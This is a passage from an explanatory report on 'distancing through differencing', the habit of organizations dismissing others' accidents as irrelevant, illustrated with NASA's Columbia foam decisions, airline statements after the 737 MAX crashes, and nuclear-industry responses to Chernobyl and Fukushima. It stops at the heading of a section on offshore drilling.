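# Distancing through differencing: how organizations dismiss other organizations' accidents as irrelevant

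## What is distancing through differencing?

Distancing through differencing is the habit of dismissing an accident elsewhere by pointing to how that place differs from one's own. Suppose a refinery manager reads that a storage tank overflowed and caught fire at a competitor's site. The manager notes that the competitor runs older pumps and a smaller night crew, then files the report and changes nothing at the refinery. The manager did think about the accident, but only to explain why it didn't apply to the refinery.

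The habit matters most in work where serious accidents are rare and very harmful. People who run a chemical plant or an airline cannot learn by ordinary trial and error. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, adds that catastrophes are too rare for such organizations to wait for them before learning. Other organizations' accidents are an obvious source of lessons, but differencing keeps people from learning many of them.

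The name comes from two American researchers, David Woods and Richard Cook. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has studied how people make decisions in nuclear emergencies, cockpits, hospitals and space mission control. Cook was an anaesthetist at the University of Chicago who ran a laboratory on how people and technology work together. In this report, the source organization is the one where the accident happened, and the receiving organization is the one whose people hear of it and decide whether it matters to their own work.

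### Woods's testimony of 2003

The phrase goes back at least to 29 October 2003, when Woods testified to a US Senate committee about NASA, almost nine months after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. His prepared statement is in the official hearing record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Future of NASA* (printed in 2016). He had probably used the term before, because he writes that "I have described" the discounting of evidence in this way.

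In the statement, Woods sorted what had gone wrong at NASA into five patterns that he knew from other accidents. The basic one was a drift toward failure under production pressure, meaning pressure to meet schedules, output or cost targets, which competes with attention to safety. Woods thought it paradoxical that an organization most needs to spend time and money on safety when it has the least to spare. He discussed differencing under another pattern, the tendency to take past success as a reason for confidence. People in a successful organization read the absence of failure as proof that the hazards are absent or under control, and they usually revise that belief late, after the evidence against it has become overwhelming.

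Distancing through differencing is one way organizations dismiss evidence from other organizations' accidents. Woods wrote that people who review a new incident focus on "differences, real and imagined, between the place, people, organization and circumstances" of the incident and their own context. They then see no lessons for their own practice, or only lessons that call for a narrow, clearly bounded response.

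Woods also predicted how people elsewhere would respond to the official report on Columbia. They would object that their technical subject or their managers were different, that they were more dedicated and more careful about safety, or that they had already fixed that specific deficiency. An engineer can check whether the technical subject is different, and it may well be. Greater dedication is much harder to check, and few people believe they are less dedicated than strangers who have just had an accident. Having already fixed the deficiency is hardly a difference in circumstances, and an organization can fix a deficiency without changing whatever allowed it to go unnoticed for years.

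Hindsight bias makes it easier to dismiss an accident by claiming to be more careful. It is the tendency to judge, once an outcome is known, that those involved should have foreseen it. Woods described the usual experiment to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Two groups judge the same conduct, but one is told that the episode ended badly and the other that it ended well or neutrally. The group that knows of the bad ending consistently finds more fault with the people involved, even after a warning that knowing the outcome may sway them. Anyone who reads an accident report also knows the bad ending. The organization that had the accident therefore looks negligent from the first page, and readers who do not feel negligent readily conclude that they are different.

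### The parts of the pattern

Woods's definition has four parts. An event happens elsewhere, and people in the receiving organization know about it. Someone compares the event with conditions in their own organization. The comparison produces a list of differences. People conclude from the list either that the event holds no lesson for them or that a small, local fix will do.

Most of the trouble comes from looking only for differences. No two plants, crews or hospital wards are alike, so a person who looks for differences will always find some, and the words "real and imagined" allow for a list in which every difference is real. An imagined difference is a factual mistake that a phone call to the source organization may be enough to correct. A real difference is harder to argue with, because showing that it doesn't matter requires an account of how the accident happened. In the refinery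 example, the competitor's pumps are older, but if the tank overflowed because a level gauge stuck and the high-level alarm took its reading from the same gauge, the pumps' age is irrelevant and the manager should have checked the gauges.

Someone who says "that could not happen here, we have newer pumps" is making much the same kind of claim as the one made in a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because a safety case is written down, a reviewer can ask for the evidence and follow the reasoning, whereas people in a meeting can accept the remark about pumps without doing either.

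It is easy to recognize afterwards when people have drawn no lesson at all. A narrow fix is more deceptive because something does change and the organization can record that it has acted. The ESReDA guidelines distinguish narrow fixes from broader learning using terms introduced by the management scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people correct the specific situation or process that figured in the incident, for example by replacing the stuck gauge. In double-loop learning, they also question the values, assumptions and policies that led to the incident. They might begin by asking why the site's engineers accepted an alarm that depended on the gauge it was there to check. When differencing does not block learning altogether, it tends to limit people to single-loop learning.

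Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010) illustrate the same narrowing in *Behind Human Error*, a textbook on why accident investigations should not end with a verdict of operator error. They use an apocryphal story, taken from the scholar Zvi Lanir, in which the lexicographer Noah Webster comes home early and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. "You surprised me," she says, and he replies that she has astonished him. Mrs. Webster lacked one fact, the time of her husband's return, and could guard against a repetition with a better lookout. No single fact would have helped Mr. Webster, because his whole understanding of his marriage was wrong. Lanir calls her kind of discovery a situational surprise and his a fundamental surprise. He also observes that people in Mr. Webster's position are tempted to act as if they were in hers. Webster might, for instance, blame the servant or dismiss what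 happened as a momentary lapse.

Woods and colleagues see this substitution in the American nuclear industry after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant on 28 March 1979. Before the accident, planners had prepared for large equipment failures but had not considered a series of small faults combining with mistaken human assessments. The first investigations addressed this problem and proposed changes in how people and machines worked together, but the industry then turned to local and purely technological remedies. Woods and colleagues credit it with real improvements, including new sensors, new guidance for operators and better emergency notification, but hold that the basic arrangements for running plants and responding to failures stayed the same. They point to a narrowed view of the cause, which they do not trace to plant managers comparing their sites with Three Mile Island.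 The case is therefore good evidence that an industry can act on a disaster and still learn too little from it, but weaker evidence that a list of differences was the reason.

### The chapter of 2006 and the chemical fire

The idea predates the phrase. In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, a short primer for health care, Woods and Cook (1999) proposed judging an organization's attitude to safety by what people say after a failure. They suggested checking whether people call for action by others, whom they consider less careful, less well-intentioned or less knowledgeable than themselves, and whether all the changes they propose are for some other group to make. Woods and Cook attributed such reactions to a "curious belief" that good intentions make a person immune to the processes that lead other people into failure. They thought the sign that learning has started is that people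 are finding out something about themselves. The differences in this early version are all of character and competence. By 2003 Woods had added differences of place, technology and management, which are more likely to be real and therefore more persuasive.

Cook and Woods give the fullest account of the idea in *Distancing Through Differencing*, and in the chapter's subtitle they call the habit an obstacle to organizational learning after accidents. The chapter appeared in *Resilience Engineering*, edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson (2006). Resilience engineering is also the name of a then-new field, whose researchers study how organizations anticipate changing risks and adapt before something fails. Cook and Woods consider continuous learning from accidents and smaller events a critical part of this ability, and they ask what limits such learning even in organizations of generally high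 quality.

Cook and Woods describe a large plant that made high-technology products. A chemical fire broke out in its clean room, where filters keep dust away from the product, during maintenance on a piece of process machinery. Safety systems detected the fire and put it out automatically by shutting off the flow of reactants to the machine. The plant was an effective organization by almost every standard, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of what Cook and Woods call the precursor event. They discounted it because they focused on the differences, real or imagined, between that event and their own situation.

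A precursor is an event that warns of a worse one. It is often a near miss, which could have caused serious harm but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* came from a project that began in February 2003 and led to a workshop that July, with papers on precursors in aviation, the chemical industry, health care, nuclear power and security operations. The organizers set out to examine the assumption, easy to make in hindsight, that people can and should recognize the signals before an accident. A near miss shows a weakness without the harm of an accident, but it is easy to discount. When an automatic system puts out a fire, people can correctly describe the event either as a hazard that nearly caused serious harm or as proof that the defences work.

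The clean-room case is more useful than a story of plain negligence for two reasons. The plant was well run, so a careless company cannot be the explanation. People at every level also shared the narrow view, including the safety officers, whose job was to take the wider one, so the explanation cannot be that managers buried bad news which the workforce understood. But this is a single case, reported by the same researchers who named the pattern. It shows that differencing can happen in a well-run organization, but other kinds of evidence are needed to show how often it does.

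### Failures that look similar

An organization can fail to learn from an accident elsewhere at any of several stages, and these failures look alike from the outside because a similar accident later happens somewhere else. The ESReDA guidelines divide learning into reporting, analysis, planning corrective actions, implementing them, and checking whether they work, and hold that learning is not effective unless people complete every step. Differencing is a failure of analysis, in which people receive and consider the report but reason wrongly about it.

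Organizations sometimes fail to learn from an accident elsewhere because the report never reaches them. *Challenges in sustaining rail safety learning lessons from others* (Ross, 2017), a paper for an international railway safety conference, gives the example of a fatal accident in the Hunter Valley in New South Wales in March 2009, when workers were lifting a new turnout (a set of points) into place. Ross expected that the investigation report would probably never become public and that it would take a punitive line, and he asked whether this was right when everyone in the industry could have learned from it. Railway managers in other countries who took no precautions after that accident were not differencing, because they had nothing to compare with their own operations. If the source organization deliberately withholds the facts, that is concealment, and the fault lies with the source.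 The guidelines accordingly list under-reporting and "self-centeredness", their word for poor learning from outsiders, as separate symptoms of failed learning.

Forgetting comes later in the sequence, after people have known of the accident and perhaps acted on it. Ross observes that corporate memory is short and often leaves with key people when they retire or move on. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz put it more bluntly, saying that organizations have no memory, only people do, and people leave. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, takes up Kletz's question of why accidents recur. He doubts that any disaster inquiry has ever failed to recommend steps to prevent another, yet similar disasters keep happening. As one remedy, he proposes a formal system for learning from incidents, so that the lesson does not depend on who remembers it. Such a system would do a lot to prevent forgetting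 but less to prevent differencing, because people can enter an event in a database, discuss it, and close the entry with the comment that local conditions are different.

These distinctions set a fairly strict standard for identifying differencing in the historical record. There must be signs that people in the second organization knew of the earlier accident, considered whether it applied to them, and gave differences as their reason for doing little or nothing. Minutes, memos and inquiry testimony can provide this evidence. Without it, ignorance or forgetfulness may explain a similar second accident just as well.

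Differencing is hardest to distinguish from people growing used to anomalies in their own operation. For example, a part shows wear that the designers did not expect, nothing bad follows, and after the tenth time nobody regards it as a warning. People in that situation reason that "it has happened to us before and we were fine", whereas in differencing they reason that "it happened to them, and we are not like them". Woods, however, did not keep the two apart. His definition covers new evidence as well as incidents, and in the testimony he applied the term to how NASA treated its own evidence of foam striking the shuttle on earlier flights, which managers had come to regard as a maintenance matter. In that passage he does not list the differences that people at NASA cited, and he says cautiously that the missed chances to reassess the foam "seem to be consistent with" what he had found in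 other cases. In his usage, then, "elsewhere" can mean an earlier flight, another shift or another department, as long as someone treats what happened there as belonging to a different situation.

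## How did NASA discount evidence from earlier events?

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing and breached its heat protection. NASA knew that foam had been hitting shuttles for two decades. Woods saw differencing in how the agency treated those earlier strikes. The record of its decisions only partly supports him, because managers mostly dismissed new strikes as similar to earlier ones that had done no serious harm.

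### Foam strikes before the last flight

Foam covered the shuttle's external tank because the liquid oxygen and hydrogen inside were so cold that thick ice would have formed on bare metal and could have broken off at launch. The design rules barred the tank from shedding debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat protection were so fragile that pressing lightly with a thumbnail left a mark. Yet on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the orbiter so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an average of 143 divots in the tiles per flight over the life of the program.

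Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a thick section of foam, shaped by hand, where the orbiter joined the tank. Only 72 of the 113 shuttle flights had pictures good enough to show whether the ramp had lost foam, and the Board found foam missing on seven of those 72.

| Launch | Foam lost from the left bipod ramp | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 (Challenger) | 19 by 12 inches | Opened an in-flight anomaly and closed it after repairing the tiles |
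| January 1990 (Columbia) | Part of a divot up to 28 inches across | Opened an anomaly, closed it, and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 (Columbia) | About 26 by 10 inches | Opened two anomalies and closed them for different reasons |
| October 1992 (Columbia) | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| March 1994 (Columbia) | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice until 2003 |
| October 2002 (Atlantis) | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Opened no anomaly and asked for a study |
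| January 2003 (Columbia) | The piece that struck the wing | Judged the strike no danger to the flight |

When NASA classified a problem as an in-flight anomaly, a named part of the agency had to solve it, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. In 1983 managers closed the anomaly for foam loss by reporting that workers had repaired the tiles, and their paperwork did not mention correcting the loss itself. They were already treating foam as a "turnaround" matter, part of the routine work of getting an orbiter ready to fly again. In 1990 engineers did address a possible cause. They suspected that trapped gas was popping the foam off and poked small holes to let it out, but NASA was still studying that explanation in 2003.

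After the 1992 foam loss, two offices closed the case for incompatible reasons. One called the tile damage an "accepted risk", NASA's term for a real threat that people understood, could not completely eliminate and did not expect to recur. The other wrote that foam loss was not a flight or safety issue at all. This contradiction shows poor communication between departments. NASA did not notice the next two losses until the Board asked it to go back through its pictures, so it could not have explained them away before then.

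Over the years NASA staff came to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning a problem they had met before, analysed and believed they understood. With each safe landing, foam strikes looked more like an acceptable risk. This is drift rather than differencing, because the reasoning relied on similarity to earlier strikes.

The decision that looks most like differencing came after the launch of Atlantis in October 2002, when foam from the ramp left a dent 3 inches deep on the ring that joined one of the boosters to the tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as had been done for every earlier loss from the ramp that was noticed. Managers declined and asked the tank's project office to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well. At the readiness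 review for the November launch, they formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses, a decision the Board counts among those most directly linked to the accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also reports NASA's reasoning that, although the piece of foam was large and did some damage, nothing serious followed and a hit of that size was unlikely to happen again. The first reason, that nothing serious followed, is drift. The second, that a repeat was unlikely, is differencing in Woods's broad sense, because it treats the October flight as an unusual case with little bearing on later flights. This second reason was weak because NASA already knew of three earlier foam losses from the same ramp and had not established why they happened.

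### Decisions during the last flight

Columbia lifted off on the morning of 16 January 2003, and foam struck it 81.9 seconds later. Nobody on the ground or in the orbiter noticed, according to a NASA teaching case (NASA, 2011). Engineers at one NASA centre found the strike on video at 9:30 the next morning, and colleagues at another found it on sharper film within the hour, according to Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*. NASA therefore knew of the strike with about two weeks of the flight left.

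A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team studied the strike. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the team had good leadership and the right expertise, but a vague charter and little direct connection to the Mission Management Team, the managers who had to decide whether the strike endangered the flight. The Board considered this lack of direct connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the debris. Spaceflight Now reproduces the Board's finding that NASA's tools for estimating the damage, including a model called Crater, were inadequate.

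In his statement to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, Woods described the result as an anomaly in limbo. The engineers could not produce anything definite, and managers under schedule pressure continued to see the anomaly as a turnaround problem. He also found that people used what looked like technical analysis to justify conclusions they had already reached.

Most of this was poor communication on top of drift. Managers believed that foam could not hurt an orbiter, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the previous autumn's decision may have encouraged them to reason the same way again. They also assumed they could do nothing about serious damage even if they found it. The Board disagreed and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. The belief that foam was harmless was so firm that the shuttle program manager still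 discounted foam as a probable cause in press briefings after the accident.

NASA's long experience was of foam damaging tiles, but this piece hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of carbon panels. That difference deserved more attention than it got. Years of repairable tile damage were poor evidence about a strike on the panels, and NASA had never tested what foam from the ramp would do to them. Someone who looked for differences between this strike and earlier ones might have found good reason for alarm.

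### The parallel with Challenger

NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, in 1986, when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Sally Ride, who served on both official inquiries, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter to the comparison. Both inquiries began by asking why NASA had kept flying with a known fault and why managers had accepted the risk in the end despite their engineers' concerns.

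The two faults had similar histories. Neither foam strikes nor O-ring erosion was supposed to happen. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage, and that conclusion became a precedent. NASA treated later incidents as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted. The Board compared NASA's experience base to an elastic waistband, which stretched to take in larger and larger departures from the design. Shortly before each accident, managers also lowered the official status of the fault. They closed the O-ring problem in the reporting system a month before Challenger's launch.

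Each fault had also given a strong warning. In January 1985 a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, and engineers later discovered that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. They realized that they needed data on how cold affects the seals, but getting it remained a low priority, partly because the erosion was within past experience and the second ring was undamaged, and partly because such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. The last reason resembles the argument about the size of the Atlantis strike in 2002. In both cases people treated the conditions as exceptional and did not find out what would happen if they recurred.

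The Board also noted differences between the O-ring and foam cases. NASA had expected tile damage from the start and budgeted for replacing tiles, so foam damage came to seem routine more easily. The O-ring engineers had documented their growing concern, but the Board found no similar record for foam. It also warned against judging the decisions in hindsight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger inquiry, had compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette, but people at NASA judged one launch at a time, and each decision seemed correct at the time.

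NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits most of this chapter to Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal. The parallel therefore partly reflects one scholar's framework, although NASA's own documents record the launch decisions and changes of status.

It is harder to say whether NASA distanced the foam problem from Challenger. The most suggestive evidence is what Arnold Aldrich, then the shuttle program manager, told the Challenger investigators. He described foam striking the underside of an orbiter, in pieces up to a foot long, and the discussions that followed over what damage would be acceptable. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he offered this as an illustration of how well the program managed risk. He was using foam as an example of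 good practice while answering for the O-rings, but he did not argue that they were different kinds of problem. When NASA later closed foam anomalies, it cited repairs, venting and past flights, not a comparison with O-rings.

### Budget, schedule and hierarchy

The Columbia accident can be explained without differencing. In its formal statement of organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists the compromises NASA made to win approval for the shuttle, years of tight resources, schedule pressure, and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one. It also lists reliance on past success in place of testing, barriers to safety information and dissent, and an informal chain of command. Any of these can do harm even if nobody dismisses an earlier event as different.

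In October 2002, the schedule gave managers a practical reason to prefer a weaker label than "in-flight anomaly" for the Atlantis foam loss, whatever they believed about foam. They had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004, a requirement that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called artificial. Delays over other faults had left no slack, so if managers had called the foam loss an in-flight anomaly, NASA would have had to resolve it in about a month or postpone the next launch.

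But NASA did ground shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in a strut assembly, because engineers could see how those faults might destroy a mission. Schedule pressure alone therefore cannot explain why NASA treated foam differently. The earlier judgement that foam was harmless must be part of the explanation, and pressure helps explain why nobody hurried to revisit it. Woods would probably accept this, since he listed drift under production pressure first among his five patterns.

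NASA's documents show which labels managers chose and what reasons they gave, but much less about their motives. The minutes of the team that managed the Atlantis flight do not record any discussion of the foam, so it is unclear how much managers were protecting the launch date and how much they believed that foam was harmless.

### The Mars report of March 2000

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is a better test of distancing than earlier shuttle flights, because the mission was run by a different part of NASA from the shuttle program. The uncrewed spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere too low on 23 September 1999. NASA appointed an investigation board and later widened its task to include lessons from other missions. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) appeared on 13 March and dealt largely with "Faster, Better, Cheaper",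 NASA's policy of doing more with less. The board concluded that some projects had cut costs and schedules until the risk became unacceptable, and warned that NASA might still be running projects close to that level of risk. It wanted managers to treat risk as seriously as cost and schedule, and to seek more money or consider cancellation when funds were inadequate.

Woods told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that this report had correctly diagnosed the trade-off between production and safety and had recommended many of the organizational changes that the Columbia investigators later repeated. He called NASA's response "slow and weak" and a missed opportunity. SpaceNews' *NASA Faster, Better, Cheaper (FBC) Task Final Report* records that the head of NASA, Daniel Goldin, did publicly praise the Mars investigators. An internal team then used NASA's *Enhancing Mission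 Success* (December 2000) to answer this report and other reviews released that March.

Woods discussed the shuttle managers' failure to heed the Mars report under a different pattern from distancing, the failure to revise an assessment as evidence accumulates. He did not claim that they ignored the report because theirs was a crewed vehicle with its own rules. A second review from the same month also counts against that explanation. The Shuttle Independent Assessment Team had examined the shuttle program itself and found that managers were using past success to justify greater risk, and that the desire to cut costs was eroding their ability to manage that risk. The program could not dismiss these findings as another group's problem, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same failures of communication when Columbia flew three years later.

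Criticism of the shuttle itself had little more effect than criticism of a Mars probe, so the differences between the two programs were probably not the main obstacle. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Shuttle report calls for NASA overhaul* quotes the Board describing a broader problem, NASA's "history of ignoring external recommendations, or making improvements that atrophy with time".

### Woods's forecast and the Diaz review

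Woods feared that people would dismiss the Columbia report too, with excuses such as "my technical topic is different". NASA's other programs could easily make such excuses. A team building a space telescope, for instance, could point out that it has no external tank and no crew. In his statement to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, Woods proposed that NASA counter these excuses with a rule against discarding an event because it looks different on the surface, since every event holds some information about general patterns of failure.

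NASA's leaders tried to prevent this kind of dismissal after the Columbia accident. The agency's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, asked Al Diaz, director of the Goddard Space Flight Center, to lead a team that would identify which parts of the Columbia report applied to the whole agency. *ASK Talks with Al Diaz* (Diaz and O'Keefe, 2004) describes the aim as keeping the report from being shelved and forgotten like others before it. The team published its results as *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (NASA, 30 January 2004). It judged 85 of the Board's 193 recommendations, observations and findings (44 per cent) to be applicable across NASA, and turned them into 40 actions and seven goals.

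The 108 items left over don't by themselves show differencing. Some of the Board's findings were purely about shuttle hardware, such as one that NASA had too few spare wing panels, which a telescope team could safely ignore. More importantly, the team had to search the whole list for what applied, the opposite of what people do when they are differencing. One theme it drew out, as NASA put it, was that staff should consider anomalies to be problems until someone proves otherwise. Managers had done nearly the reverse with the foam from Atlantis. NASA also held a week of discussions in which staff throughout the agency considered what Columbia meant for their own organizations, and it hired a consulting firm, BST, to assess the safety culture of the whole agency.

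This is good evidence that NASA's leadership rejected the excuses Woods had predicted, but weaker evidence that people in other programs changed how they worked. NASA's (2004) plan for carrying out the 40 actions, published on 30 March, assigned each one to an office and required detailed plans within 45 days. At least eight of the actions begin with the word "review", including one on the procedures for identifying anomalies, and an office can review a procedure without changing it. Frederick Gregory, NASA's deputy administrator, admitted in the preface that many of the agency's problems were not new, and that some had come up after Challenger and others in the report of December 2000. Gregory knew some of this history firsthand, because as head of safety in 2000 he had signed his approval of the Mars report.

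## How have hospitals and hazardous industries explained away others' accidents?

NASA's records contain few explicit statements that an accident elsewhere did not apply to the shuttle. Such statements are easier to find in aviation, nuclear power and offshore drilling, where reporters and legislators often ask soon after an accident whether the same thing could happen at home. But the people who answer want to reassure the public, and their answers don't always match what their organizations do in private.

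### Better pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, flight software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added it to improve handling and guard against a stall when pilots flying by hand raised the nose steeply. On the Lion Air flight, it probably responded to a stall that was not happening. AirlineGeeks' *United CEO Declines Need for Additional 737 MAX Training* reports that the pilots countered it at least 26 times before the crash.

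After the accident, United Airlines, which also flew the MAX, sent its pilots an internal bulletin telling them to make sure they could regain control if the automation unexpectedly put the aircraft into a dive, according to Skift's *United Airlines Warns Pilots on Issue That Plagued Fatal Lion Air Flight*. In public the airline sounded much less concerned. On 12 December its chief executive, Oscar Munoz, told reporters that United's pilots needed no extra training on the MAX, according to AP's *United CEO no more pilot training needed on new Boeing jet* (2018). "When any trouble arises, our pilots are trained to fly the damn aircraft, period," he said.

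Todd Insler, who led the United branch of the Air Line Pilots Association, had made much the same argument in November. AVweb's *UAL Union* reports that he questioned why his national union was pressing Boeing for more information about MCAS. He thought that pilots did not need to know the details of every automatic system and could already handle "runaway trim", in which the mechanism that holds an aircraft's pitch steady moves without a command. AirlineGeeks quotes him as saying that "our training will see us through any scenario related to an MCAS failure". He promised that the union would be "fully engaged" if the accident findings called for changes, which is reasonable during an investigation. But he expressed confidence about any scenario before investigators had established what happened in Indonesia.

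In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also crashed. Preliminary investigations found that MCAS failures contributed to both accidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Daniel Carey, an American Airlines captain and president of another pilots' union, told a House subcommittee that it was "presumptuous and not supported by fact" to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. He pointed out that Ethiopian had a MAX simulator and no US airline did.

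Carey had an interest in defending pilots, and owning a simulator does not prove that crews practised for this failure in it. His stronger point, in testimony reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, was that before the crashes there had been no robust training in how to respond if MCAS failed. United could therefore claim only that its pilots had better general skills. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* discusses the argument over the crews under the heading "The Pilot Response Blame Game". The same chapter covers a ten-second test scenario by a Boeing test pilot that the committee labels "catastrophic", which weakens the view that ordinary skill was enough.

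No United 737 MAX crashed, so we don't know whether United's pilots would have coped, but some crews surely handle a sudden dive better than others. United also responded to the Lion Air crash with a bulletin, which is closer to the narrow, clearly bounded response in Woods's definition than to a refusal to learn.

The excuse's validity also depends on who uses it. Pilot skill may have been relevant to an airline judging its own risk, but it was hardly relevant to Boeing, which sold the same aircraft all over the world. Carey told the subcommittee that Boeing does not make aircraft only for American pilots.

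### Different reactors

The nuclear industry has used differences in equipment to dismiss each of its three best-known accidents. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) traces the habit back to Three Mile Island. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that the design of the RBMK, the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible". Soviet authorities repeated the claim and, according to *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014), also considered Western safety culture inferior to their own.

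The 1983 claim was right in one sense. At Three Mile Island the core overheated after losing cooling water, whereas at Chernobyl the reactor's power surged out of control during a test. But the claim only ruled out a repeat of the Three Mile Island sequence, and nothing about Chernobyl's RBMK design prevented small faults and human misjudgements from combining in another way.

Western officials then did the same in reverse and called Chernobyl "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". They had better grounds, because an RBMK could gain power as its cooling water boiled away and lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. The same explosion was therefore very unlikely at a typical Western plant. Downer objects mainly to how experts then routinely left Chernobyl out of their estimates of nuclear risk in general. He found a late example on the website of India's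 nuclear commission, which compared the risk of living beside an "intelligently-designed (i.e., not RBMK)" plant to that of driving 125 feet.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The water disabled the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Downer, a sociologist of technology, asked why people still trusted official calculations that such accidents were almost impossible. He found four arguments, which he calls defences, for trusting the calculations despite the accident.

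| Defence | Claim | Example after Fukushima | Downer's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | The assessment did not really fail | The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant could count as a "success", given a disaster its designers had not considered | Foreseeing natural hazards is part of the assessment |
| Relevance | The failed assessment was unlike others | Commentators stressed the age of the reactors and the faults of Japan's regulators | An American company designed the reactors, and American authorities had approved the type |
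| Compliance | The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules | Reporters found that the operator, TEPCO, had concealed breaches for years | People break rules everywhere, and no set of rules covers every situation |
| Redemption | The assessment was flawed, but experts have fixed it | Regulators announced reviews and action plans | Nobody can know how many errors remain |

The relevance defence is the plainest form of differencing. The compliance defence becomes differencing when people add that their own staff do follow the rules. The redemption defence is close to the excuse Woods predicted at NASA, that the organization has already fixed the deficiency. People who use the interpretive defence deny that the assessment of Fukushima failed, so they do not need to distinguish their plant from Fukushima.

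Many commentators pointed to the age of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The British columnist George Monbiot called it "a crappy old plant with inadequate safety features", and said that using it to argue against modern reactors was like using the Hindenburg airship to argue against modern air travel. He noted that the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, of a later design, had not failed in the tsunami. His argument is fair for reactors not yet built, but it is less reassuring about those already running, since, as Downer observes, 23 American plants still used the Fukushima design.

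Reactor age was only part of the problem. According to Downer, many kinds of reactor had reserve power that was poorly protected against water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) admitted after its own review that its assessments "do not adequately weigh the risk" of threats to emergency generators. Operators of newer reactors still needed to check where their generators stood.

Others emphasized how extraordinary the earthquake and tsunami were. Downer replies that geologists knew of a similar tsunami in the same area in the year 869, and that their data suggested one about every thousand years. In 2007, an earthquake stronger than engineers had anticipated damaged another Japanese plant, and several analysts then pointed out that Fukushima was vulnerable. In August 2011, an earthquake in the United States also exceeded design predictions, at the North Anna plant in Virginia. Operators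 of an inland plant can rule out a tsunami, but they cannot conclude from this that their predictions about other hazards are right.

The arguments about people are harder to judge. Japan's nuclear regulator had a conflict of interest because it was subordinate to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and TEPCO had behaved badly. Downer answers that reports of misconduct and weak regulation appear in every country with nuclear power and a free press. Those reports show that other countries have such failings, but not that the failings are as serious as Japan's. His reply works best against the official claim that a reactor would have a severe accident only once in 100,000 years. When the estimated risk is that low, even a few cases of rule-breaking can make the estimate wrong. A regulator who claims only to be more independent than Japan's may well be right, and may have a somewhat safer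 industry as a result.

British officials seem to have chosen a difference to emphasize before anyone had studied the Fukushima accident. The Ferret reports that Britain's business department emailed nuclear companies and their trade body on 13 March, two days after the tsunami. In a message written soon after the accident, a civil servant there argued that the department needed to present events in Japan as "all part of the safety processes of this 1960's reactor". The writer was planning what to tell the public, so the message is good evidence of how the department wanted people to see Fukushima, but not of what British reactor inspectors thought.

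The same caution applies to much of Downer's material. He deliberately does not separate journalists, officials and industry experts, because he thinks they depend on one another for information. He therefore treats newspaper columns alongside regulators' decisions, although columnists have no control over how reactors are run. Regulators did respond to Fukushima. The European Union announced that it would reassess all its nuclear plants, and in March 2012 the NRC ordered changes to deal with power outages and fuel pools. The orders were "immediately effective", but Downer points out that operators had until the end of 2016 to comply. The NRC also licensed new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply its wider lessons from Fukushima, although its chairman voted against doing so. Germany went much further and shut eight of its 17 plants within months.

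Downer accepts that experts can sometimes be right to dismiss a single bad result. An amateur who measures the boiling point of water as 98 degrees, for example, probably has a faulty thermometer. But he compares the public to Charlie Brown in the *Peanuts* comic strip, who keeps trying to kick a football that Lucy always pulls away, because each time she gives him a plausible reason to trust her again. Each nuclear accident may have had unusual features, but experts who exclude every accident as unusual never compare their predictions with the whole record. By one estimate that Downer cites, serious meltdowns have happened about once in every 3,000 years of reactor operation. That estimate rests on few accidents and changes if Fukushima counts as three meltdowns rather than one, but the rate is still far higher than one in 100,000.

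### Different waters

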